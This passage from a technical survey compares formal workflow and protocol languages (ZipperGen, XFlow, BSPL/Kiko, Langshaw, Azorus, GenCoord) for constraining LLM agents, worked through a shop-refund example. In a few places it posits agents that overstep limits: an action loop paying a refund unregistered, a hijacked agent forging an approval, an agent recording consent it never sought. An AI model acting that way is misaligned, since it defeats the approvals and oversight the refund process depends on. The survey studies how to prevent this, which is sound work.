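    act Planner: record that nobody reviewed the plan
Planner → Executor: plan
act Executor: result = execute(plan)
Executor → Orchestrator: result
act Orchestrator: summary = finalize(critique, result)
```

An arrow is a message. A line that starts with `act` is an action, which can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision. The workflow specifies each action's inputs and outputs but not how the action works. `@ Planner` makes Planner the owner of the choice, so only Planner decides which branch to take. Loops also have owners.

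In this workflow, the Planner sends the plan to the Reviewer and can then send it to the Executor without waiting for the review, so the Reviewer and the Executor may work at the same time. Each pair of participants has a separate channel in each direction, and messages on one channel arrive in the order they were sent.

Suppose the Orchestrator simply polls, which means that it repeatedly checks its incoming channels and takes the first message it finds. The following run is then possible:

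1. The Planner decides that the plan needs a review and sends it to the Reviewer.
2. The Planner sends the plan to the Executor.
3. The Executor finishes quickly and sends its result to the Orchestrator.
4. The Orchestrator takes the result, although the Reviewer has not yet opened the plan.

No continuation can make this run correct. The Orchestrator should receive the critique and then the result if there is a review, and only the result if there isn't. By taking the result first, it acted as if there were no review. In practice, it might write a summary with the default critique, "no review", while the human reviewer is still reading.

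ZipperGen prevents this with control messages. When it projects a choice, it finds all the participants that appear in either branch and makes the owner tell each of them the outcome. Here they are the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. The Executor does the same thing in both cases, so it needs no control message. The Orchestrator's program becomes:

```
receive choice from Planner
if choice = review:
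    receive critique from Reviewer
receive result from Executor
summary = finalize(critique, result)
```

If the result arrives early, it now waits in the Executor's channel until the Orchestrator has received the critique.

Some workflows cannot work without such messages. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, A and B each perform one step per round of a loop until A tosses a coin that shows tails. B never sees the coin and gets no other message, so A must tell it in every round whether to continue.

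The review workflow would be a bad model for refunds, because a payment must wait for the decision. In the same notation, the shop could write:

```
act Supervisor: approved = decide(proposal)
if approved @ Supervisor:
    Supervisor → Payments: proposal
    act Payments: receipt = issue_refund(proposal)
    Payments → Support: receipt
    act Support: notify(receipt)
else:
    Supervisor → Support: refusal
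```

The payment agent receives the supervisor's choice, then the proposal, and only then pays. Because the proposal comes from the supervisor, the payment agent uses the amount the supervisor approved. The notice is part of the support agent's program, so every completed run with a refund includes a notice. Projection also ensures that the payment agent receives a refusal, so it does not wait for a proposal that won't come.

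The order holds even if a model misbehaves, because ordinary code executes each local program and calls the model only inside actions. The enactability results of Ferrando and colleagues assume that every agent follows its part, and here code ensures that it does. But this protection does not cover what happens inside an action. If `decide` were an agent loop with access to the payment tool, it could pay a refund in the middle of the action, and the workflow would not register it.

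ZipperGen runs each participant in its own thread and stores messages, choices and results in a database. After a restart, it replays the stored history and continues from there. It stores human decisions as tasks, and in one of the included examples, a person who has already given an approval does not have to give it again. The first version of llmcontract lost its state after a restart.

### What the deadlock-freedom theorem covers

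Bollig and colleagues prove two results about well-typed workflows, in which senders and receivers agree on each message's type. The first is that projection preserves meaning. Every run of the global workflow corresponds to a run of the local programs with control messages added, and deleting the control messages from any complete run of the local programs gives a run of the global workflow.

The second result is deadlock freedom, which means that the workflow can still finish however far the participants have got and in whatever order. Formally, for any partial run M of the local programs, there is a complete run M′ with M ⪯ M′, meaning that M′ continues M for every participant.

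The hard case in the proof is a sequence of two parts, P₁ and then P₂. Participants reach the boundary between them at different times, so the Executor may be in P₂ while the Reviewer is still in P₁. Participants who are behind can always complete P₁ in a way that fits what the others have already done in P₂. This is the central lemma, and it gave ZipperGen its name. All the results have machine-checked proofs in Lean. Projection requires no search, and the total size of the local programs is at most proportional to the size of the workflow times the number of participants.

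The theorem guarantees that a workflow can still finish, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will. It covers finite runs, so it assumes that every loop eventually ends. It does not guarantee that a scheduler gives every participant a turn, or limit how long an action may take. If the supervisor never answers, the refund workflow waits forever, yet it counts as deadlock-free because an answer would let it continue. Bollig and colleagues leave it to future work to add timeouts for model calls that never return.

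The theorem also does not cover what the models write. In another example, two models read a patient's notes and assess whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies. They exchange reasons and reconsider until they agree or reach a round limit. If they still disagree, the workflow returns "unknown". The projected programs cannot deadlock, but the models may agree on the wrong diagnosis.

### Workflows written by a planning model

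Sometimes the shop cannot write the workflow in advance because the steps depend on the task. In ZipperGen, a planning model can write one during the run. The model receives the task, the names of the available workers and a list of actions with their input and output types. ZipperGen then checks the syntax, the types and whether every variable has a value where a participant uses it. If the workflow passes, ZipperGen projects and runs it. Projection matches sends with receives, so the model doesn't have to, and the deadlock-freedom theorem applies as it does to a workflow written by a person.

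Bollig and colleagues tested this with the expression (2 − 4) · (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x), which the planner had to distribute over three calculators. The division is impossible when x = 3, and the instructions defined the whole result as 0 in that case. Each model had five runs for x = 2 and five for x = 3. It had up to eight attempts per run and received the error message after each rejected workflow.

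| Model | Accepted on the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

All these models are old, and newer ones would probably produce valid workflows more reliably. Even so, GPT-4.1 (last row) always wrote a valid workflow, but four of its ten results were wrong. In those four, the planner had set only the fraction to 0, so the result was −10.

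A planner could make a similar mistake with the shop's rules by generating a workflow that pays first and asks the supervisor afterwards. ZipperGen would accept this workflow because it is well-typed and free of deadlock. The shop should therefore leave `issue_refund` off the planner's list of actions and keep the payment in the fixed part of the workflow. This works because a generated workflow cannot access the outer workflow's participants or variables and only returns a value to it.

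### Causal Past Logic: deciding while a message is in transit

A choice in ZipperGen normally depends only on the owner's own variables. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, adds conditions about what other participants have done. In the main example, a TestRunner tests a software patch, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The TestRunner may report that the required tests have passed and later find a failure in further tests. The part of the Committer's condition that concerns the tests is

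@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The operator @TestRunner refers to the TestRunner's latest event that is causally visible to the Committer. An event is causally visible if a path leads from it to the Committer's decision in the message sequence chart. The equation requires the tests and the merge proposal to concern the same version of the patch. The second part uses the "since" operator to require that the tests passed at some point and that the TestRunner has recorded neither a failure nor a new test cycle since. The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" whenever it starts on a new version, so a pass for an old version cannot count for the new one.

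Every participant tracks what is visible to it with a vector clock, a list of counters that record how many of each participant's events are causally visible. A participant adds 1 to its own counter at each of its events and attaches the whole clock to every message. The receiver compares the attached clock with its own, keeps the larger value for each counter, then adds 1 to its own counter. Messages also carry the latest known truth values of the formulas and the variables they need.

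In the example, the clock below lists the TestRunner, the Orchestrator (which proposes the merge) and the Committer, in that order. The table leaves out the events before the tests passed.

| Event | Clock after the event |
|---|---|
| TestRunner records a pass | (1, 0, 0) |
| TestRunner sends the pass to the Committer | (2, 0, 0) |
| Committer receives the pass | (2, 0, 1) |
| TestRunner finds a failure | (3, 0, 0) |
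| TestRunner sends the failure, which stays in transit | (4, 0, 0) |
| Orchestrator sends the merge proposal | (0, 1, 0) |
| Committer receives the proposal | (2, 1, 2) |
| Committer decides | (2, 1, 3) |

When the Committer decides, its clock contains two of the TestRunner's four events. The latest visible status is the pass, so the condition holds and the Committer merges a patch that has already failed a test.

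Information can also reach the Committer indirectly. If the TestRunner had told the Orchestrator about the failure before the proposal went out, the proposal would have carried the newer status, and the condition would have been false even without a direct report. An old report that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information, because its clock has a lower count. Bollig proves that the value each participant computes equals the formula's true value for that participant's causal past, and has checked the core of the proof in Lean.

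Whether the merge is acceptable depends on how much harm it could do. No participant can act on a message it hasn't received, so it must decide without the message, wait, or ask. A central log might show the failure sooner, but it too must receive the report before the Committer can read it. The risk seems acceptable for a merge, since the team can undo the merge when the failure report arrives. It would not be acceptable for a large refund if the supervisor's revocation were in transit, because the shop may not get the money back. For such a refund, the workflow should make the payment agent ask for the current status immediately before paying. The supervisor could still revoke the approval between the answer and the payment, so the final check belongs in the payment transaction, as with order cancellations under Agent-C.

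The wording of a condition also matters when no event is visible. If the Committer sees no event from the TestRunner, any formula that starts with @TestRunner is false, so the condition above blocks the merge. But if an author instead wrote ¬@TestRunner(status = failed) to mean "no failure", the condition would be true and would allow a merge before any test had run.

A coding agent can write such conditions. Bollig gave OpenAI's Codex, running gpt-6-astra, short descriptions of two tasks and ZipperGen's guide for coding agents, and ran each task three times. All six final workflows were correct. In one run of the harder task, Codex first applied "since" to the deciding agent's own history instead of the remote agent's. It found the mistake through tests it had written and corrected the condition.

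### XFlow: values that have to earn their place in shared state

ZipperGen assumes that an action returns values of the right types and forwards them without further checks. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on checking what an action returns. Its developers worry that one agent's invented fact or malformed output could become part of what all the other agents rely on.

An XFlow workflow is a text document that a compiler turns into a program. Headings divide the workflow into stages, ordinary prose becomes instructions for the agents, and marked blocks contain the rules the system enforces. A block can specify which values an agent may read and write, which stage comes next, or when responsibility passes to someone else. A rule written only in prose does not affect the order of stages. The compiler rejects references to unknown values, agents or stages before anything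 runs.

Shared values are called symbols. Each symbol has a type, a source policy (who may propose a value) and a commit policy (what must happen before others may rely on it). "Commit" has its database meaning here: it makes a value final. A refund amount that requires human approval would go through these states:

| State | Meaning | Refund amount |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | the symbol has no value yet | the session starts |
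| proposed | an agent has supplied a value | the support agent proposes $42 |
| validated | the value has the declared form and an allowed source | $42 is a number and comes from the support agent |
| pending human | the value awaits a decision | the supervisor sees $42 |
| committed | later stages may rely on the value | the payment stage reads $42 |

If a check fails or the supervisor refuses, the value becomes invalid, and the workflow can request another proposal, follow a different branch or stop. XFlow applies related changes together or not at all, so no agent reads a partial update.

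XFlow also tracks whether a computed value is still current. Suppose XFlow computes a symbol `within_limit` from the refund amount. If the amount changes, XFlow marks `within_limit` as stale and computes it again. These safeguards help only if the payment tool takes its amount from the committed symbol.

The checks on form cannot determine whether a value is true, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. An agent allowed to write the symbol `customer_confirmed` could therefore record consent it never asked for, as with Agent-C's `action_confirmed` tool. The workflow's author can prevent this with XFlow's source policy by allowing only a human to supply the symbol.

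Protocol state also controls which tools can be called. XFlow can block a tool that changes data until the trace contains the required confirmation or disclosure. For refunds, whoever writes the workflow could give `issue_refund` only to the payment agent and have the payment stage start only after the amount is committed.

### XFlow on τ³-bench

Li and colleagues tested XFlow on τ³-bench, a successor to τ²-bench, with two models. They compared a baseline ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with the same agent under XFlow's constraints. They measured task success in a single attempt per task. They also measured compliance, the share of runs that broke none of the rules they had extracted from the benchmark's policy text.

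| Model | Domain | Task success without → with XFlow | Compliance without → with XFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Retail | 65.5% → 63.2% | 96.5% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Airline | 61.2% → 62.0% | 91.8% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Telecom | 56.1% → 56.1% | 77.2% → 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Retail | 87.6% → 85.8% | 95.6% → 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Airline | 81.6% → 85.7% | 87.8% → 93.9% |
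| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Telecom | 99.1% → 100% | 63.7% → 100% |

Compliance rose in all six cases and task success changed little, but most of the compliance gains were small in absolute terms. The airline percentages fit a total of 49 or 50 tasks, so DeepSeek's improvement there amounts to a drop from six violations to three. The large gain was DeepSeek's in telecommunications, where the plain agent solved almost every task but broke a rule in more than a third of them.

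Li and colleagues also report a "conditional pass" rate, which they describe as the share of runs that both succeeded and complied. In every row, this figure equals the success rate multiplied by the compliance rate, to within rounding. That product would be the true share only if success and compliance were independent. For DeepSeek on airline tasks, they report a rise from 71.6% to 80.4%. The separate rates show only that the true share was between 69.4% and 81.6% without XFlow and between 79.6% and 85.7% with it, so it may not have risen. In telecommunications, DeepSeek's true share did rise, from at most 63.7% without XFlow to 100% with it.

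One pair of conversations shows what counted as compliance. A customer wanted to change the passenger name Mei Lee to Mei Garcia. The plain agent asked whether the date of birth was still correct, and the customer said yes and asked it to just update the name. The agent made the change, which Li and colleagues counted as a violation because the customer had confirmed the date of birth but not the change itself. The XFlow agent asked whether it should proceed and waited for a yes. The plain agent did violate the policy on a strict reading, but the violation was fairly harmless because the customer had just repeated the request.

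The same kind of gate can also improve the result. In a programming task from SWE-bench Verified, an agent had to fix a login form in the web framework Django. Its first patch turned a number into text, and a local test failed. Without XFlow, the agent submitted the patch anyway. XFlow blocked submission until a test passed, and the agent went on to find the correct fix. Across the whole benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 79.8% of the tasks with XFlow and 77.4% without it, a difference that could be partly due to chance.

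XFlow can also use a fixed rule for a calculation instead of leaving it to the model. One question about company accounts was which firms used more cash for investing than their operations produced. A plain retrieval system included Texas Instruments because its investing figure, 1,253, was larger than its operating figure, 849. But a positive investing figure means that cash came in. XFlow computed "cash used" by a rule that applies only to negative figures, so it left the company out. A shop could compute the refundable amount from the order in the same way.

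τ³-bench and SWE-bench Verified both test one agent at a time, so these results say little about coordination among several. Nor do Bollig and colleagues report how often ZipperGen's control messages prevent a failure in a realistic workload. The case for ZipperGen rests on its proofs, and the case for XFlow's shared state rests mostly on its design.

### Pact and Syntropy

ZipperGen and XFlow assume that the participants work for the same organization, or at least accept its workflow. Pact is meant for agents with conflicting interests, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. In the bookseller protocol, the seller looks up a fixed price and the buyer accepts any price within the budget, but real agents might do neither. A Pact protocol can therefore mark a step as a free choice, state what each agent values, and include facts that neither agent controls, such as the book's quality.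 The protocol then defines a game, and an agent can calculate whether taking part is worthwhile.

Gopinathan and colleagues built a solver in which each agent models the other's reasoning to a limited depth. A naive buyer treats a high price as a sign of high quality. The seller anticipates this and asks a high price for every book. As the depth of reasoning increases, the buyer trusts the price less. This resembles the "market for lemons" that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Pact is at an early stage and has no formal semantics yet. It helps predict whether an agent will want to follow a protocol, but does not enforce the protocol.

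*Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) describes Syntropy, which runs before any agent does. Given one participant's part of a multiparty session type, a language model proposes variants that could safely replace it. In the paper's example, an aggregator collects updates from two clients, p and then q. On a real network, q's update may arrive first. A variant that receives from q before p is safe, but one that drops q's update while q still sends it can lead to deadlock.

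No algorithm can decide in every case whether a replacement is safe, so Syntropy uses a checker that accepts only safe variants but also rejects some safe ones. It applies a quick test after every token and the full check at the end. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, these checks raised the share of well-formed variants that were valid from 60.4% to 99.2%. The higher figure is almost guaranteed, because the same kind of checker filtered the variants and then scored them. The 60.4% is more informative, because it means that about two in five well-formed variants were invalid without the checks, even though the model had been specially trained on such protocols. A shop that lets a model revise its refund protocol should run a checker on the result before any agent uses it.

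## Information protocols and commitments between agents

ZipperGen and session types both start from an order of messages. Munindar Singh, Amit Chopra and their colleagues have objected to this approach since the early 2000s. In their work, agents represent separate people or companies, such as a buyer and a seller, who may have good reasons to act earlier or later than a protocol's designer expected. As alternatives, they developed information protocols, which state what a sender must and must not know to send each message, and commitments, which state what one party owes another. Most of this work concerns conventional software agents, but two systems from 2026 use commitments with language models.

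### Two objections to a fixed order

Yolum and Singh, in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, argued that protocols written as sequences of actions limit how flexibly agents can carry them out. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, give an example in which a buyer requests an item and may then pay at any time, while the seller may ship as soon as the request arrives. The payment and the shipment can cross in transit without either party violating the protocol.

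If payment and shipment can happen in either order, a language based on message order has to treat this as a choice between "payment, then shipment" and "shipment, then payment". If the buyer chooses to wait for the shipment, the seller can't know this and may be waiting for the payment. Chopra and colleagues found that Scribble, a practical language for multiparty session types, rejects the protocol for this reason, as do two languages based on trace expressions. The designer can fix the problem by imposing an order, but then one party has to wait for no business reason.

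They also object that the order of messages does not capture what the messages mean. Scribble checks the type of each value but not the value itself, so a seller could answer a request for figs with an offer of jam. Even a correct message can be ambiguous. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) point out in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* that a "quote" may be the last trading price on a stock exchange or an offer to sell, and only an offer obliges anyone to do anything.

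Chopra, Christie and Singh also develop the main alternative, so its top result on their test cases is not surprising. The objection to fixed orders is also weaker for a refund workflow inside one company, because the company wants the payment to wait for the approval. The objection would matter more if the customer also had an agent and the two agents negotiated.

### BSPL: what the sender must know

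The alternative is BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which Singh introduced in 2011. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, illustrate it with a protocol called Purchase, which has two roles, Buyer and Seller, and four messages:

| Message | Sender | Parameters marked "in" | Parameters marked "out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `RFQ` (request for a quote) | Buyer | none | `ID`, `item` |
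| `Quote` | Seller | `ID`, `item` | `price` |
| `Buy` | Buyer | `ID`, `item`, `price` | `done` |
| `Reject` | Buyer | `ID`, `price` | `done` |

In BSPL's own notation, the second message is `Seller -> Buyer: Quote[in ID key, in item, out price]`. The four messages could appear in any order in the file without changing the protocol. Each parameter has one of three markings, although this example uses only two of them:

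| Marking | Condition for sending | Effect of sending |
|---|---|---|
| in | the sender already knows the value | the message passes the value on |
| out | the sender does not know a value yet | the message sets the value |
| nil | the sender does not know a value | the parameter still has no value |

A party knows a value if it has sent or received a message containing that value. These conditions are called information causality. The key, here `ID`, identifies one run of the protocol, so a buyer can have several purchases open at once. Information integrity means that each parameter has at most one value per key. After a request for a ball with ID 10, a quote for a hat with ID 10 violates integrity, but a quote for a hat with ID 11 does not conflict with the request.

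The markings determine what each party can send at any point. For a purchase with ID 1:

| Latest event | Buyer may send | Seller may send |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | RFQ | nothing |
| Buyer sends RFQ | nothing | nothing |
| Seller receives RFQ | nothing | Quote |
| Seller sends Quote | nothing | nothing |
| Buyer receives Quote | Buy or Reject | nothing |
| Buyer sends Buy | nothing | nothing |

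The seller cannot quote at the start because `Quote` needs an ID and an item, which the seller learns from the request. The buyer cannot buy before the quote arrives because `Buy` needs the price. `Buy` and `Reject` exclude each other because both set `done`, which can be set only once.

This purchase runs in a fixed sequence only because each message needs a value from the one before. The crossing payment and shipment need no such sequence:

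```
Buyer -> Seller: Request[out ID key, out item]
Seller -> Buyer: Shipment[in ID key, in item, out status]
Buyer -> Seller: Payment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
```

After the request, each party knows the ID and the item, so each can act without waiting for the other. If the payment arrives before the request, the seller can still ship, because the payment also contains the ID and the item.

The tool suite includes a checker for safety and liveness. A protocol is safe if no run can give a parameter two values, and live if every run can still complete. Suppose the author mistakenly writes `out paid` in `Shipment` too. Both parties could then set `paid` at the same time, so the protocol is unsafe. It also isn't live, because no message sets `status` any more. The checker finds both faults and prints an example run for each.

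The marking `nil` lets one message disable another. In an extended version of Purchase, the seller can withdraw a quote by sending `Rescind`, which sets the parameter `rescinded`. `Buy` marks this parameter `nil`, so the buyer can no longer send `Buy` after receiving `Rescind`. But `nil` depends only on what the sender knows, so the buyer can still send `Buy` while `Rescind` is in transit, just as ZipperGen's Committer could merge a patch before the report of a failed test arrived.

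### A refund as an information protocol

In BSPL, the shop's refund could look like this:

```
Support -> Supervisor: Propose[out ID key, out amount]
Supervisor -> Payments: Approve[in ID key, in amount, out decision, out approval]
Supervisor -> Support: Refuse[in ID key, in amount, out decision, out outcome]
Payments -> Bank: Pay[in ID key, in amount, in approval, out outcome]
```

The payment agent cannot pay before the approval, because `Pay` needs the value `approval`. It must pay the amount the supervisor approved, because each ID has only one amount. It also cannot pay the same proposal twice, because the first payment sets `outcome`. With llmcontract and Concordat, the shop had to write its own check that the amounts match, and with Agent-C it needed an extra rule against double payment.

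The choice of key determines how many refunds the support agent can propose for one order. With the ID as the key, the agent could propose a second refund for the same order under a new ID, and the protocol would treat it as unrelated to the first. If the order number were the key, the agent could make only one proposal per order, so it could not try again after a refusal.

The supervisor sends the approval directly to the payment agent because, if the support agent forwarded approvals, a faulty or hijacked support agent could make one up. A receiver in Kiko checks only whether a message contradicts what the receiver already knows, so the payment agent might accept the fake approval.

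### Kiko: checking a message before sending it

Kiko is a Python framework for programming agents that follow BSPL protocols. Each agent has an adapter, a program that sits between the network and the agent's decision code and works as follows:

1. When a message arrives, the adapter checks it for contradictions with the agent's history and stores it.
2. The adapter works out which messages the agent may now send. It presents each one as a form, with the `in` values filled in and the `out` values blank.
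3. A function written by the developer, called a decision maker, picks some forms and fills in the blanks.
4. The adapter checks the completed forms and sends either all of them or none.

Suppose a buyer, Bob, has asked for quotes on a bat (ID 1) and a ball (ID 2), and the seller has quoted $5 for the bat. Bob's adapter offers three forms: a new request, `Buy` for the bat at $5, and `Reject` for the bat. If Bob's code mistakenly fills in both `Buy` and `Reject`, the adapter sends neither, since both would set `done`. Christie and colleagues decided against having the adapter send a compatible part of the set, because it would then be making an arbitrary business decision.

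The adapter makes these checks using only its own agent's history, so there is no central monitor. It also works on networks that lose or reorder messages, because a repeated message adds no information and an agent can therefore resend it safely. Christie and colleagues prove that Kiko agents can reach only states that the protocol allows. They also prove that, if all messages arrive, suitable decision makers can produce any run that the protocol allows.

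The guarantee covers only what is in the protocol. In another of their examples, Bob asks Alice to approve each purchase through a separate protocol called Approval. `Buy` has no `in` parameter for Alice's answer, so the adapter would send `Buy` whether or not she had agreed. Only Bob's own code can make the purchase wait for her answer. A shop that wants the adapter to enforce an approval has to make the approval an `in` parameter of the payment message, as in the refund protocol above.

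### Langshaw: who wins a conflict

A BSPL author has to ensure that two parties never set the same parameter. Langshaw, a later language from the same group (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024), lets both parties try to set it and specifies whose attempt succeeds. It describes protocols as actions on a shared record instead of messages. Each value has a "sayso" ranking of who may set it. For example, `Seller > Buyer: price` means that both may set the price but the seller has priority.

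*Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026), which runs Langshaw protocols, gives an example with this ranking. After a buyer requests a quote, the seller quotes a price at the same moment as the buyer tries to accept at a different price. Both actions set `price`, so the quote succeeds and the acceptance fails, and the buyer can then accept at the quoted price. If each party has priority on a different value that both are trying to set, both attempts fail.

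Langshaw also lets a protocol designer declare conflicts between actions directly. A "nono" means that two actions exclude each other, such as accepting and rejecting the same quote. A "nogo" works in one direction. For example, the seller may not instruct the shipper after a rejection, but may do so before the rejection or at the same time. These rules can fail if different parties perform conflicting actions at once. If the designer forgets the conflict between `Accept` and `Reject`, a buyer could accept a quote, wait until the seller has instructed the shipper, and then reject the quote just as the shipper delivers, even though `Reject` and `Deliver` exclude each other. Langshaw's checker can find such faults before the protocol runs.

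Rankings could help when a supervisor revokes an approval just as the payment agent is about to pay. The shop could make both `Revoke` and `Pay` set the value `status` and give the supervisor priority. If both act at the same time, the revocation succeeds and the payment fails. The real transfer must wait until the adapter has determined which action succeeded. If the agents communicate by messages, enforcing the priority also requires extra coordination, which Langshaw's compiler adds when it translates the protocol into BSPL.

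### Commitments and their life cycle

None of these protocols requires anyone to send anything. A seller who takes the money and never ships has still followed `Request`, `Payment` and `Shipment`. Singh and colleagues use commitments to express that the seller owes the goods.

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* gives the usual definition of a commitment, in which C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent) means that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. For example, an offer to sell creates C(seller, buyer, the buyer pays, the seller ships).

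Yolum and Singh built protocols out of commitments in *Commitment Machines* (2001). A commitment machine describes each state of a protocol by the commitments that exist in it, and each action by how it changes them. Agents can follow the original sequence or make other legal moves to deal with exceptions and opportunities. For instance, a seller might ship to a regular customer before the customer formally accepts. Parties can also revoke or modify commitments, but according to *Commitment Machines*, other commitments almost always restrict this. In *Formalizing Communication Protocols for Multiagent Systems*, Singh later generalized the idea to protocols that never terminate.

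Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025), in *Azorus*, combine commitments with BSPL for agents written in Jason. In their example, the seller's offer creates a commitment to ship within five time units if the buyer pays within five. The time units in the paper are seconds, but days are more realistic. A commitment can go through five events:

| Event | Meaning | For the offer |
|---|---|---|
| created | the commitment exists | the seller makes the offer |
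| detached | the antecedent came true in time, so the debtor owes the consequent | the full payment arrives within five days |
| expired | the antecedent did not come true in time | no full payment arrives within five days |
| discharged | the consequent came true in time | the seller ships within five days of the payment |
| violated | the debtor owed the consequent and did not deliver it in time | the seller has not shipped by then |

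Azorus uses the specification to generate a query for each of these events, and an agent can use the queries to decide what to do. The example protocol has only six kinds of message between a buyer, a seller and a bank, but it has 658 possible complete runs, so programming each run separately would be impractical.

Chopra and colleagues show why an agent needs both a protocol and commitments. An agent that knows only the protocol might ship as soon as a payment arrives, even if the offer had already expired. An agent that knows only its commitments might both ship the item and refund the payment. The protocol prevents this because the shipping and refund messages set the same parameter, `Status`.

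### A refund promise with a deadline

In the same example, the offer also creates a promise of a refund. If the seller violates the commitment to ship, the seller must refund at least the amount paid within two days:

```
commitment RefundCom Seller to Buyer
  create offer
  detach violated OfferCom
  discharge refund[, detached RefundCom + 2]
    where "Amount >= Payment"
```

`OfferCom` is the commitment to ship. The condition in square brackets means that the refund must come less than two days after `RefundCom` became detached. Suppose the item costs $10 and the seller never ships it:

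| Day | What happens | Commitment to ship | Refund promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the seller makes the offer | created | created |
| 3 | the payment of $10 arrives | detached, shipment due before day 8 | no change |
| 8 | the seller has not shipped | violated | detached, refund due before day 10 |
| 9 | the seller refunds $10 | no change | discharged |

If the seller refunds only $8, or nothing at all, the refund promise is violated on day 10.

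The example also shows how easily a specification can miss a case. If the buyer pays on day 6, the offer has already expired. The seller then has no obligation to ship, so failing to ship is not a violation and the refund promise never becomes detached. The seller has the money and owes neither the item nor a refund. A shop would need a separate commitment to return late payments.

The protocol can also make the promise impossible to keep. If the seller ships late, on day 9, the shipment sets `Status` and the adapter blocks the refund. The seller then violates the refund promise on day 10, even though the buyer may be satisfied with the late delivery. Whoever writes the two specifications has to check them together.

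### Detecting a broken promise

An agent breaks a promise by failing to act, so the monitor has no call to withhold, as it would with a premature refund. As with response obligations, the monitor can detect the violation once the deadline passes but usually cannot perform the action for the debtor.

Chopra and colleagues describe a buyer who waits for the item before paying and a seller who waits for payment before shipping. Both wait forever, even though the protocol is live. The researchers don't regard this as a fault in the protocol, because independent parties are free not to act. A buyer who trusts the seller, or is spending only a small amount, may decide to go first.

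A shop can more easily ensure that a commitment is fulfilled when it controls the debtor's code. An Azorus agent can start a refund automatically as soon as the refund promise is detached. It can also look up which commitments it would violate within the next ten seconds and fulfil them in time. If another company owes the refund, the shop's monitor can only report the violation, send reminders or trigger agreed compensation. The tool suite includes a reminder policy in which a seller who has shipped the goods reminds the buyer daily until payment arrives, up to five times.

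The parties may also disagree about whether a promise was broken. Chopra and colleagues note that a seller who has received no payment cannot tell whether the buyer never sent it or the network delayed it. *Tosca* (2017) lists incompatible conclusions about commitments among the main problems of decentralized systems. In Azorus, each agent records when it sent or received a message. If the seller sends a refund just before the deadline and it arrives just after, the seller's records show that the promise was kept, but the buyer's show that it was broken. The contract should therefore specify whether the deadline applies to sending or arrival.

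Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, proposes that when people's AI agents deal with each other, each side should keep a ledger of commitments and both sides should sign important changes. This could reveal disagreements about commitments earlier. Liu's working implementation covers only one person's agents, so the mechanism for commitments between people remains a proposal.

### Language models and BSPL

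No published study appears to have tested language models on a BSPL protocol. The guarantees above rest on proofs about the adapter, and the example agents run hand-written code. It is therefore unknown how often a model would complete its task under such a protocol, or how it would react when the adapter rejects a message.

Kiko's forms look well suited to language models. An adapter could present each form as a tool, much as Concordat offers only the tools that the protocol currently allows, but with the known arguments already filled in. In the refund protocol, the model would see a payment of $42 for proposal 17 and could choose only whether to make it. Free text would still be a problem, because the model could promise the customer a refund in an ordinary chat message that the adapter does not treat as part of the protocol.

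### GenCoord: commitments in Minecraft

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses commitments to coordinate two language model agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, and agent B sees which of them has to craft it. A should hand over wooden planks if B has to craft the table, or the finished table if A has to craft it.

A's model writes a proposal in a compact notation, with the steps A will take and the steps it asks B to take. If the proposal doesn't fit what B knows, B can answer with a counteroffer, and A revises the proposal. Fixed rules then check that both sides agree on what A will hand over and that no steps depend on each other in a circle. If the plan passes, it becomes two commitments:

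```
C(A, B, true, B receives the planks)
C(B, A, B receives the planks, the finished table is in the order chest)
```

A's obligation is unconditional, while B owes the table only after receiving the planks. A program turns the agreed steps into game actions and checks the agents' inventories to confirm that the handover took place. Ordinary code carries out these steps, so the model cannot change them partway through. GenCoord therefore largely avoids the problem of making agents fulfill their commitments, but only because both agents run software that executes whatever they agreed.

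Zhu and colleagues compared the compact notation with two other formats, using a local model with 0.8 billion parameters:

| Format | Tasks completed | Output tokens | Median time to reach a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact notation | 128 of 128 | 79 | 2.3 s |
| JSON with the same fields | 128 of 128 | 268 | 7.1 s |
| Conversation | 128 of 128 | 266 | 7.1 s |

JSON was no faster than conversation, so the compact notation saved time because its messages were shorter, not because they were structured. With a larger DeepSeek model, the agents completed all 768 tasks using the compact notation and 766 through conversation. Committing to several steps at once helped more. On task types absent from training, agents that did this succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed to one step at a time.

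These comparisons do not show that commitments prevent failures, because the agents in the conversation setting also formed commitments before they acted. Zhu and colleagues got more informative results by measuring separately whether agents kept their commitments and whether they completed the task. In one test, the researchers gave the agent false feedback about who had to do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, but completed none of the 480 tasks. In another test, agents had to work out the assignment from a written description. Of the 2,198 tasks that failed after a commitment was formed, 2,181 failed because the agents faithfully carried out the wrong assignment. A refund agent could similarly keep a promise to pay $42 when the customer was owed $24.

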